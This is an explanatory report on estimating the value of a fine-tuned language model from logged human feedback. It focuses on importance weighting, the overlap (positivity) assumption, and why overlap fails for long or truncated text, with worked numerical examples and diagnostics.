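# When a Fine-Tuned Language Model Leaves the Range of Its Logged Human Feedback

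## What does it mean for a model's outputs to lie outside the logged feedback?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a large amount of text. In later stages, known as fine-tuning, they adjust the model so that people like its answers better. For this they need records that each contain a prompt, a response and a human reaction, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. A collection of these records is called *logged feedback*, or *the logs*.

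*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a log of 1 million examples from the Meta AI chatbot, whose users could press and hold on a response to give it a Love Reaction. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user gave the reaction. A classifier trained on these examples was one of three scoring models used in fine-tuning. Other logs record feedback on text that people wrote, such as the Reddit upvotes and Amazon ratings mentioned in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024).

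The logs contain human reactions only to the responses people were shown, whether a person or a model wrote them. Fine-tuning is meant to change what the model writes, so the new model may produce responses for which the logs contain no feedback. Developers normally gather new human feedback after each round of training, which is expensive. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) examines whether they could instead evaluate the new model using feedback on another model's responses. This is a counterfactual question because it concerns how people would have reacted to text they were never shown.

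In many fields, a new policy is hard to evaluate because trying it is too risky. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, by Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues, gives the example of prescribing a drug under an untested rule. A new language model is easier to try. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that generating text is cheap but having experts grade it is expensive. We can therefore generate as many responses from the new model as we need, and only the human reactions to them are missing.

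### Potential outcomes, policy value and importance weights

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *logging policy*, written π₀, is the model or other source that produced the logged responses. The *target policy*, written π, is the fine-tuned model whose performance someone wants to estimate or improve.

Let x be a prompt, y a response and r the recorded reaction, here a number from 0 to 1. A person who sends prompt x could receive many different responses. Statisticians call the reaction that person would have to each one a *potential outcome*, written r(y) for response y. The logs contain r(y) only for the response the person saw. Lin and colleagues assume that each reader has one potential outcome for every possible text, and they average these outcomes over the population of readers. Below, m(x, y) is that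 average for response y to prompt x.

The *policy value* is the average human outcome if the target policy answered the prompts:

V(π) = E[ Σ π(y | x) · m(x, y) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the target policy answers x with y, the sum runs over all possible responses, and E averages over prompts. The *importance weight* of a response compares the two policies:

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

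A weight of 5 means that the target policy gives the response five times as often as the logging policy did. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. Landesberg and Narayan therefore calculate the weight by running the logged text through both models and taking the exponential of the difference in log probability. This requires access to both sets of probabilities, which people who use a model through a commercial interface often lack, as Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) note in *OTROPE*.

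The running example is a prompt with three kinds of response. A could be a brief stock answer, B a longer one, and C a worked explanation that the old model rarely wrote and that people would like much better.

| Kind of response | Logging probability | Target probability | Importance weight | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.9 |

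The logging policy's value is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.513. The target policy's value is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.80, so the fine-tuning worked well. But C contributes 0.63 of that 0.80, and there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) that C never appears in a log of 100 records.

The example is easier than real cases in one way, because it treats all responses of the same kind as interchangeable. Real logs contain individual texts, most of which occur only once.

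### The conditions under which logs can answer the question

We can compute the policy value from the logs if three conditions hold. Researchers in causal inference have used these conditions for decades, and *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) states them for generated text.

*Consistency* means that the recorded reaction is the potential outcome of the logged response, r = r(y). It fails if, for example, a phone screen cut off the second half of the response and the user rated only the first half.

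*No unmeasured confounding* means that, given the prompt, the factors that determined which response a person saw are unrelated to how that person would react to any response. Lin and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails. People who use hate speech are more likely both to engage with hateful posts and to rate them highly, so the ratings overstate how favorably readers in general would respond to such posts. Their remedy is crowdsourced data, in which annotators receive texts at random.

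Prompts that users write themselves raise a subtler problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a hypothetical system used by both medical experts and lay users, in which the experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. The condition still holds if the target policy will serve the same people sending the same prompts and the old model chose its responses using only the logged prompt, because then only chance determined which of the possible responses a given prompt received. It fails if someone uses the experts' approval to predict how lay users would like the same jargon.

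This report concerns *overlap*, also called positivity or common support, which requires every response that the target policy can give to have positive probability under the logging policy: π₀(y | x) > 0 wherever π(y | x) > 0. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar begin from a stricter version, in which every combination of a prompt and two responses has positive probability. Learning how people would judge any text requires the stricter version, but estimating the value of one target policy only requires the logs to cover the responses that policy can give.

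### Four ways to estimate the value

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) averages the logged outcomes after multiplying each by its importance weight. With n records,

V̂(IPS) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Responses that the target policy favours count for more, and those it has largely given up count for less. Under overlap the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated sets of logs, and the proof takes two lines:

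E[ w r ] = E[ Σ π₀(y | x) · (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) · m(x, y) ]

= E[ Σ π(y | x) · m(x, y) ] = V(π)

The first line uses consistency and the absence of confounding to equate the average logged reaction to y with m(x, y). The logging probabilities then cancel to give the second line. They cancel only where they are positive, but overlap guarantees that the sum still includes every response the target policy can produce.

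IPS can be unbiased and still give an estimate that is far off. If 100 records contain 90 of A, 9 of B and 1 of C, and each has exactly the mean outcome for its kind, IPS correctly returns 0.80. If C doesn't appear, it returns 0.17, and if C appears twice, it returns 1.43, which is above the scale's maximum of 1. The standard error is 0.63 with 100 records and 0.06 with 10,000. Taufiq and colleagues note that if people reacted the same way whatever the response, a plain average of the logged outcomes would be enough, and the weights would only add noise. The usual measure of the problem is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. The usual remedies are clipping, which caps the large weights, and trimming, which drops the records or regions with poor overlap.

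*Self-normalized IPS* divides by the average weight:

V̂(SN) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it can't leave their range. London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) briefly justify the division in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*. Under overlap the expected average weight is exactly 1 (in the example, 0.90 × 0.11 + 0.09 × 2.22 + 0.01 × 70), so dividing by the average weight changes nothing with enough records. With few records it introduces a bias, which they prove shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. But the constant in their bound depends on the variance of the weights. For the weights of A, B and C and 100 records, the bound is about 3, which guarantees nothing for outcomes between 0 and 1. It would take about 30,000 records to reduce the bound to 0.01.

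The *direct method* uses no weights. It starts from an *outcome model* m̂, which predicts the human outcome from the prompt and the response. One lets the target policy answer N prompts and averages the predictions for its responses ỹ:

V̂(DM) = (1/N) Σ m̂(xⱼ, ỹⱼ)

Bhargava and colleagues observe that this method needs only samples from the target policy, not its probabilities, but does poorly if the outcome model is biased. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) explains that this bias tends to arise because the outcome model is fitted without regard to the target policy, so the fit may be good mainly in places that the target policy seldom visits. In the example, about 90 of every 100 records concern A.

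The *doubly robust estimator* adds a weighted correction for the prediction errors in the logs:

V̂(DR) = V̂(DM) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ rᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The correction averages zero if the outcome model is right, and it removes the model's error on average if the model is wrong but the weights are right. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average product of the relative error in the logging probabilities and the error in the outcome model, so it is zero if either error is zero. They also tested the estimators on nine classification datasets recast as logged decisions. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimator had a lower variance than IPS. But those datasets had between 4 and 26 possible actions, and the logging policy chose among them uniformly, so no weight could exceed 26 and overlap held by design. The experiment is good evidence for the formula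 but gives little evidence about how the estimators would perform on text.

To compare all four in the example, suppose an outcome model is correct about A and B. It has no data on C, so it gives C the same 0.6 as B. In the table, the model stays the same and the number of B responses stays at 9.

| Times C appears in 100 records | Chance | IPS | Self-normalized IPS | Direct method | Doubly robust |
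|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.43 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.01 |

The true value is 0.80. Three of the estimates in the top row look reasonable, but their agreement is no evidence that they are correct. Self-normalized IPS gives 0.57 because it averages over only A and B. The direct method gives 0.59 because its outcome model assigns C a rating like B's. The doubly robust estimator also gives 0.59 because there is no logged error on C for it to correct.

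### Never and hardly ever

*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) defines a positivity violation as a case where some subgroup "rarely or never" receives a treatment. "Never" describes a *structural violation*, an overlap failure in which the logging policy gives a response probability exactly zero, and "rarely" describes a *practical violation*, in which the probability is positive but too small for the response to appear in logs of realistic size.

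Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, illustrate the difference between structural and practical violations with a table of made-up patients. All 15 patients in one subgroup took the treatment. Perhaps patients of that type could not have gone without it, which would make the violation structural. Or perhaps each had a 1% chance of going without it and the sample happened to include none who did, as it would 86% of the time, which would make the violation practical. The data are the same in both cases, so only background knowledge can distinguish them. More records can in principle fix a practical violation, which is a failure of *estimation*. They cannot fix a structural violation, which is a failure of *identification*, because the quantity is undefined from the logs. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes a practical violation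 in which the data in the region are sparse, but every value of interest is still formally supported and the standard identification formula still applies.

Terminology varies. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) uses "practical violation" only for treatments that are poorly represented in the sample, and "near violation" for treatments whose probability is close to zero. The two occur together in logs of a fixed size, so this report uses "practical" for both.

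Researchers disagree about how often overlap fails for text. Schweisthal and colleagues call overlap "often implausible" for complex actions such as messages. Lin and colleagues expect that the requirement is "unlikely to be binding", given the structure of text data and the common practice of first fine-tuning a model to the domain of the logs. This is hard to reconcile with their own example, in which each reader receives one text at random from a fixed corpus. Any text outside the corpus has logging probability zero, but a language model gives positive probability to a vast number of such texts, so overlap, read literally, fails by design. Bhargava and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting both policies to a finite list of the most frequent responses to each prompt and rescaling the probabilities. The restriction makes the problem well defined but excludes any response that is not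 on the list.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) derives the exact bias that a structural violation causes in IPS. The estimate is off by the part of the target policy's expected outcome that comes from responses the logging policy cannot give. If the logging policy in the example never wrote C, the IPS estimate would converge to 0.17, which is too low by 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, and collecting more records would not correct it.

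In effect, IPS gives every unsupported response an outcome of zero, but where zero falls on the rating scale is arbitrary. If we subtract 1 from every rating, outcomes run from −1 to 0, the mean outcomes become −0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, and the target policy's true value is −0.20. Without C, IPS now converges to 0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.20 × (−0.4) = −0.13, which is 0.87 on the old scale. The logs and the two policies are the same, but a gross underestimate has become an overestimate because zero used to be the worst possible rating and is now the best. Sachdeva and colleagues call such unsupported responses blind spots. These responses have not been evaluated, so their absence from the logs is not evidence that they are bad. C is in fact the best of the three, but we could not use logs without C to distinguish this case from one in which people detest it.

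### Preferences and reward models

Many logs hold no ratings. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward and the probability of preferring y to y′ depends on the difference:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( reward(x, y) − reward(x, y′) )

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. A *reward model* is a kind of outcome model, a network fitted to the logged choices so that its scores reproduce them as well as possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that only differences in reward can be learned from the choices, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero, so an estimator that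 fills gaps with zeros is even harder to justify for reward scores than for ratings.

When the feedback consists of comparisons, overlap depends on which pairs of responses are compared. If the logging policy generates both responses, only 0.18% of comparisons are between B and C, and there is a 13% chance that C doesn't appear in any of 100 comparisons.

Fine-tuning against a reward model amounts to using the direct method as a training signal. The model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but then scores a policy that moves further from that start as training goes on. By the time a model gives C 70% of the time, most of its estimated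 value comes from the score for C, a kind of response that made up 1% of the logging policy's output.

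## Why does overlap fail for text when every sentence has some probability?

A language model picks each token by giving every entry in its vocabulary a score and turning the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is never zero, so every token has positive probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that the support condition holds for every language model with a softmax output, which means the old model could have written any response the fine-tuned model writes.

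Because every sentence has some probability, structural violations can't occur as long as the logging policy samples from its unaltered softmax. Practical violations still can, because the softmax sets no lower limit on the probabilities. A tiny probability is harmless in itself. If the logging policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, but the target policy may give it much the same probability, and then the importance weight is close to 1. The problem arises when the two probabilities differ by a large factor, which happens easily in long text.

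### Small differences multiply

The importance weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

w(x, y) = Π π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If the target policy gives every token of a 200-token response 5% more probability than the logging policy does, the weight is 1.05 to the power 200, or about 17,000. If it gives every token 5% less, the weight is about 0.00004. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, point out that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with response length because each weight is a product of per-token ratios.

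The usual measure of the distance between the two policies is the *KL divergence*, the average log importance weight over the target policy's own responses, measured in nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A difference of 0.01 nats per token is small, corresponding to token probabilities that typically differ by about 14%. But the KL divergence of a response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so this difference adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000.

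Suppose that, across the logging policy's responses, the log weight follows a normal distribution with variance s. Its mean must then be −s/2, because the weights have to average 1. Two standard facts about the normal distribution give the rest. Among the target policy's responses, the log weight has the same variance but a mean of +s/2, so the KL divergence is s/2. And the average squared weight is exp(s). The effective sample size (ESS) is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which for a large log of n records comes to

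ESS ≈ n · exp(−s) = n · exp(−2 · KL)

| Tokens in the response | KL divergence (nats) | s | ESS as a share of the records | Records needed for an ESS of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 37% | 270 |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 1.8% | 5,500 |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 0.0045% | 2.2 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 49 billion |

By the same calculation, half of the target policy's responses have a weight above exp(s/2). At 200 tokens, such responses make up 2.3% of the logging policy's output, so a log of 1,000 records would hold about 23 of them. At 1,000 tokens, they make up about 4 in a million, so a log of 100,000 records would probably contain none, even though the softmax gives them all positive probability.

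These figures are approximate and can be too high or too low. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested the same formula on single-token ratios in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. One copy of a small model wrote responses while a second copy learned from them and diverged from the first. The formula predicted that the ESS would fall below half of the records at training step 14, but the ESS did so at step 11, when the average log ratio had reached only −0.15 nats instead of the predicted −0.35. The ratios had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with most close to 1 and a few far from it.

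In the running example with responses A, B and C, the formula instead gives too low an ESS. The KL divergence is 2.9 nats, so the formula gives an ESS of 0.3% of the records, but the true figure is 2.0% because no weight can exceed 70. Real responses also vary in length, and the log ratios of neighbouring tokens may rise and fall together, which makes the variance of their sum larger than the sum of their variances. The exponential growth doesn't depend on a normal distribution, however. If 200 independent token ratios each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.02, the average square of their product is 1.02 to the power 200, or about 52, compared with 55 in the normal case.

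Checking tokens one by one can miss a lack of overlap. Suppose a logged answer opens with an apology that the fine-tuned model is 10,000 times less likely to produce than the earlier model, and both models assign the same probabilities to every token after it. Each later token then has a ratio of 1, but the whole response has a weight of 0.0001. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes this pattern in reinforcement learning, where the ratios of later tokens look moderate even though the current policy would hardly ever produce the words before them.

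### How many records would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general answer. The number of records has to be roughly the exponential of the KL divergence. "Roughly" covers a fluctuation term, the typical distance of the log weight from its mean among the target policy's responses. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a log of n = exp(KL + t) records, the average error of IPS is at most

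exp(−t/4) + 2 · √P( log w > KL + t/2 )

where P is a probability over the target policy's responses. The first term shrinks as the log grows beyond exp(KL). The second shrinks only once t is large compared with the fluctuations, that is, once few of the target policy's responses have weights far above the typical one.

The theorem also has a converse. If the log is smaller than exp(KL) by a factor well beyond the fluctuations, IPS fails even when every rating is 1. The estimate should then be 1 but will almost always be too low.

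Self-normalized IPS gets that case right by construction, but Chatterjee and Diaconis give another where it fails. In terms of feedback, suppose people give a 1 to responses with small weights, which the old model wrote often, and a 0 to responses with large weights, which are typical of the new model. A log that is too small contains only responses with small weights, so self-normalized IPS returns exactly 1, although the target policy's true value is close to 0.

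One of their examples works as a miniature language with two words, heads and tails. Each logged sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, and its exponential is about 3,700. The log of the probability ratio fluctuates by about 3.9 nats, a factor of nearly 50 either way, so the theorem gives only a loose range for the number of samples required, from under 100 to nearly 200,000. A calculation from the variance of the weights instead gives 2.8 million.

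*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains why the two kinds of calculation disagree. The variance, like the ESS, depends on squared weights, so a few rare, enormous weights can dominate it. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the effect of large ones. The exponential of the KL divergence never exceeds the average squared weight, but the gap between them has no upper limit, and the variance can be infinite when the KL divergence is finite. For the 1,000-token responses in the worked example, the exponential of the KL divergence is 22,000 and the average squared weight is 485 million.

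*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper criterion that settles which of them to rely on and closes the gap left by the fluctuation term. The result concerns estimates of a rare event's probability, but it also covers the simple case of an outcome that is always 1. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if the number of records becomes large compared with the weight of nearly every response the target policy generates.

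In the worked example, 97.5% of the target policy's 200-token responses have a weight below about 370, so several thousand records would be largely sufficient. For 1,000-token responses, the corresponding weight is 140 million. The exponential of the KL divergence greatly underestimates the number of records needed at this length, because half of the target policy's responses have weights above it. It becomes a better guide on the logarithmic scale as responses get longer, because the KL divergence grows in proportion to length, while fluctuations in the log weight grow only with the square root of length. At 10,000 tokens, the divergence would be 100 nats and the fluctuations 14 nats, and the required number of records would have more than 30 digits whichever estimate is used.

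Measuring rare kinds of response takes still more data. Suppose developers want to know how often the fine-tuned model gives dangerous advice, and the true rate is 1 in 1,000 responses. An absolute error of 0.01 would be ten times that rate, so they need an estimate with a small relative error. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of records required then depends on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's distribution over dangerous responses alone and the logging policy. If those responses have the same average log weight as the rest, this adds the logarithm of 1,000 to the exponent, which multiplies the required number of records by 1,000.

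### Longer text needs closer models

Many guarantees in causal inference assume *strict overlap*, which puts a fixed limit on the weights. In a study that compares treated with untreated people, strict overlap requires that, given a person's recorded characteristics, the probability of being in either group never exceeds 1 − η, for some fixed positive number η. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out what this assumption implies when a study records a lot about each person.

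For text, the two groups are the target policy's responses and the logging policy's responses to the same prompt, and the characteristics are the tokens. Mix equal numbers of both. Strict overlap with η = 0.01 means that no response allows a reader to be more than 99% sure which model wrote it, or equivalently that every weight lies between 1/99 and 99. D'Amour and colleagues show that the KL divergence is then at most

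(1 − 2η) · ln( (1 − η) / η )

which is 4.5 nats for η = 0.01. The number of tokens doesn't appear in the formula. But the KL divergence is a sum over tokens, so the average difference per token can be at most 0.0225 nats in a 200-token response and 0.0045 nats in a 1,000-token response. The 0.01 nats of the worked example is within the first limit and exceeds the second. In general, the permitted difference per token shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the length. The proof needs only two distributions over a sequence and a limit on their ratio, so it carries over from personal characteristics to tokens.

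D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can approach perfect accuracy in predicting the treatment, however much information it has. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that in studies of people, this result exposes a conflict between two assumptions. Recording more about each person makes unmeasured confounding less likely, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, so overlap becomes less plausible. With language models, length alone is enough to make overlap less plausible, because a slight habit of style that no one would notice in a sentence can identify the model over several pages. If a classifier approaches perfect accuracy in identifying the model as responses get longer, strict overlap fails.

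D'Amour and colleagues note that overlap can still hold with any number of characteristics if the groups differ only through some simple summary of them. In the running example, fine-tuning might change only how often the model chooses A, B or C, and not the wording within each kind. Every weight would then be 0.11, 2.22 or 70, however long the responses were. If fine-tuning also changes the wording, each further token can add to the difference.

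### Where exact zeros come in

The softmax argument applies to the model's own probabilities, but the software that generates text often changes them before it draws a token. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists the common rules:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p.
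- Min-p sampling keeps tokens that have at least a given fraction of the most probable token's probability.
- Epsilon sampling keeps tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

Top-p and top-k sampling set the probability of every token they exclude to exactly zero. Suppose a single token decides whether a response is of kind A, B or C, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps A and B, which together reach 0.99, and removes C. Top-k sampling with k = 2 does the same. The logging policy can then never write C, although its softmax still gives C a probability of 0.01. If the fine-tuned model gives C a probability of 0.70, anyone who calculates weights from the softmax will get a finite weight of 70 for C and no sign that the overlap violation is structural.

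Longer responses are also more likely to have zero probability under the logging policy. If the tokens outside the nucleus have 1% of the target policy's probability at each step, only 13% of its 200-token responses stay inside the nucleus throughout. The logging policy could not have written the other 87%. Even without fine-tuning, most of the old model's responses could fall outside the range of its truncated logs if it were sampled without truncation.

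Engineers ran into this problem when training models on text written by slightly older versions of those models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that truncation makes the two policies' sets of possible tokens differ, which "violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilizes training". DeepSeek stores which tokens truncation removed at each step and removes the same tokens from the policy in training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) also describes this remedy but uses a simpler one, turning truncation off when generating the responses.

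One remedy is to remove the same tokens from both policies, which restores overlap by narrowing the target policy. The resulting estimate is valid for a fine-tuned model that keeps the old restrictions, but it provides no information about responses those restrictions exclude. The other remedy is to turn truncation off before collecting the data. This lets unusual responses into the logs, but it also exposes the people who give feedback to some poor ones.

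Another common setting is *temperature*, which the software divides the scores by before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable and rare ones rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of C in the single-token example falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000, and its weight rises from 70 to about 5,700. No probability is zero, so this is a practical violation. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the logs contain one response per prompt and every other response has a logging probability of zero.

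Filters have a similar effect on whole responses. If a safety filter blocks certain answers before users see them, the logging policy is the model and filter combined, which gives those answers zero probability. This matters when a developer later relaxes the filter or trains the model to handle such requests better.

Finally, a prompt may be missing from the logs. The definition of overlap so far has assumed that logged prompts come from the same population as the prompts the fine-tuned model will receive. If a company launches its chatbot in a new country, or adds a feature that lets users upload contracts, some prompts will have no counterpart in the logs. In principle, each record then needs a further weight, equal to the frequency of its prompt in future use divided by its frequency in the logs. This ratio is undefined for a prompt that never occurs in the logs, however similar the two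 models are.

### The response must also receive a rating

Even a response that appears often may have no human reaction attached to it. Most users of a chatbot read the answer and move on. Let ρ(x, y) be the probability that a person who sees response y to prompt x rates it. Evaluation from the rated records alone needs a second overlap condition, that ρ(x, y) is positive for every response the target policy can give. If we know ρ, we can correct for it by dividing each weight by it:

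V(π) = E[ o · w(x, y) · r / ρ(x, y) ]

where o is 1 if the person gave a rating and 0 if not.

The two conditions can fail together. Suppose the logging policy answers 10,000 prompts and writes C for 100 of them. Users rate 5% of A and B responses but only 0.5% of C responses, perhaps because C is long and people leave once they have found what they need. The log then has a 61% chance of containing no rated C. If it contains one, that record has a combined weight of 70 divided by 0.005, or 14,000.

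A positive chance of a rating is not enough if people's decision to rate a response depends on their reaction to it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people who see a response like it and 100 dislike it. If 1% of the satisfied people and 10% of the dissatisfied people rate it, the log will contain 9 favourable ratings and 10 unfavourable ones. Approval among the logged ratings is then 47%, although 90% of the people who saw the response liked it. The formula above doesn't correct this because ρ depends only on the prompt and the response. The Meta AI log has no missing ratings, but a 0, which records no Love Reaction, can mean that the person disliked the response, was indifferent to it or never uses reactions.

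A similar problem arises in automated training. Li and colleagues note that some systems filter responses by their reward, or put off long responses until a later batch. The remaining responses are no longer a fair sample of what the model wrote. They remedy this by choosing the contents of a batch without regard to the outcomes.

### Unknown or wrong logging probabilities

All these calculations require the probability that the logging policy gave to each response. If people wrote the logged text, there is no record of these probabilities, so an analyst has to train a model to imitate the writers and use its probabilities instead. Errors in those probabilities multiply across tokens, just as real differences do. An error of 1% in the same direction on every token changes the weight by a factor of 7 over 200 tokens and about 21,000 over 1,000. Random errors of 1% mostly cancel, typically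 changing the weight by about 15% over 200 tokens.

Even the owner of the logging model can get the probabilities wrong, because companies usually generate text with one program and train with another. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two such programs running the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same sentence. The programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens, and in some places the most probable token differs.

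The likely cause is rounding, since the programs carry out the same sums in different orders and with different precision. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the discrepancies stay small in an ordinary model but have a heavy tail in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. In one such model, a few ratios were so large that correcting with the exact ratios made the theoretical bound on the training error more than 20 times as high as making no correction.

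Li and colleagues measured the discrepancy that arises when the generating program stores the same model in a compressed 8-bit format. It was about 0.02 nats per token, twice the difference between the two models in the worked example. Without the compression, it was below 0.001. Over long responses, the 8-bit discrepancy added up to 8.9 nats, enough to change a weight by a factor of about 7,000 without any fine-tuning.

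Other errors come from record-keeping. The program may report probabilities from before it applied top-p sampling, even though it drew the token from the distribution after top-p. Or the log may store only the text, which someone later splits into tokens again. The same word can be one token or two, and the model gives the two versions different probabilities. Li and colleagues recommend recording the distribution that actually produced each token and the original token identifiers.

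Wrong logged probabilities cause bias even where overlap holds. If the log records the probability of C as 0.005 when it was 0.01, the weight of C becomes 140 instead of 70. IPS then converges to 1.43, above the maximum rating of 1. Self-normalized IPS converges to 0.84, which looks plausible but is above the true value of 0.80. Comparing a model with itself can expose such errors, since every weight should then be 1. Landesberg and Narayan include a test with identical models for this purpose.

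## How can overlap failure be detected?

Most checks for overlap examine the importance weights of the logged responses. They require little extra computation because anyone who uses IPS has already calculated the weights. But a response that never entered the logs has no weight, so most of these checks can give a better result when the evidence is worse. Other checks compare the logs with new responses from the target policy.

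### How missing evidence can make the weights look better

Two logs of 100 records from the running example could differ by chance in a single record. The first contains C once, and the second contains no C and one more A.

| Measure | 90 A, 9 B, 1 C | 91 A, 9 B, no C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight's share of the total | 70% | 7% |
| ESS | 2.0 | 19.9 |
| Average weight | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Self-normalized IPS (true value 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.57 |

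The *largest weight's share* is the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In the first log, C's weight of 70 is 70% of the total of 100, so the estimate depends mostly on one person's reaction. In the second log, the largest weight belongs to a B response and is only 7% of the total.

The ESS is 100² / 4,946 = 2.0 in the first log and 30.1² / 45.6 = 19.9 in the second. Losing the only record of C, the target policy's most common response, raises the ESS tenfold even though it makes the estimate worse. This happens because the ESS measures how evenly the weight is spread over the records in the log, and the remaining A and B records have fairly similar weights.

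*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) makes the same point about methods that draw samples from several sources. When several sources produce samples in the same region, the weights can look well balanced even though few of the sources contribute anything distinct. The paper proposes a measure that also accounts for how similar the samples are. The equivalent for logged feedback would be a log pooled from five older models that all answer alike, which adds records but no new kinds of response.

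Even as a measure of precision, the ESS formula is only an approximation. Its value runs from 1, when one record has all the weight, to n, when all n records have equal weight. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains that the formula stands in for a more meaningful quantity, the true ESS, which is intractable to calculate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) compares the two in a case where both are available. The target and the source of the samples are bell curves of the same width, with centres up to three standard deviations apart. The formula overestimates the true ESS with 4, 16 and 256 samples, and the gap grows as the curves move apart and overlap less.

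The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example in which overlap failure is obvious. It estimates the mean of a standard normal distribution restricted to values above 5, using samples from the unrestricted distribution. Only about one sample in 3.5 million exceeds 5, so a small run usually contains none. Every weight is then zero, the ESS is zero divided by zero, and the textbook's graph has no curve for such runs. With a language model, the ESS is always defined, even when overlap fails, because the softmax gives every logged response some probability under the target policy.

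In the table, only the average weight reveals the missing C. Its expected value is 1 under overlap, but here it is 0.30 because the records contain only A and B, which make up 30% of the target policy's output. The shortfall of 0.70 is the probability of C. The spread of the weights in the second log gives the average a standard error of only 0.06, so 0.30 is more than 11 standard errors below 1. The check also works for long text. In a log of 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each, with the difference of 0.01 nats per token used earlier, the average weight would usually be below 0.5.

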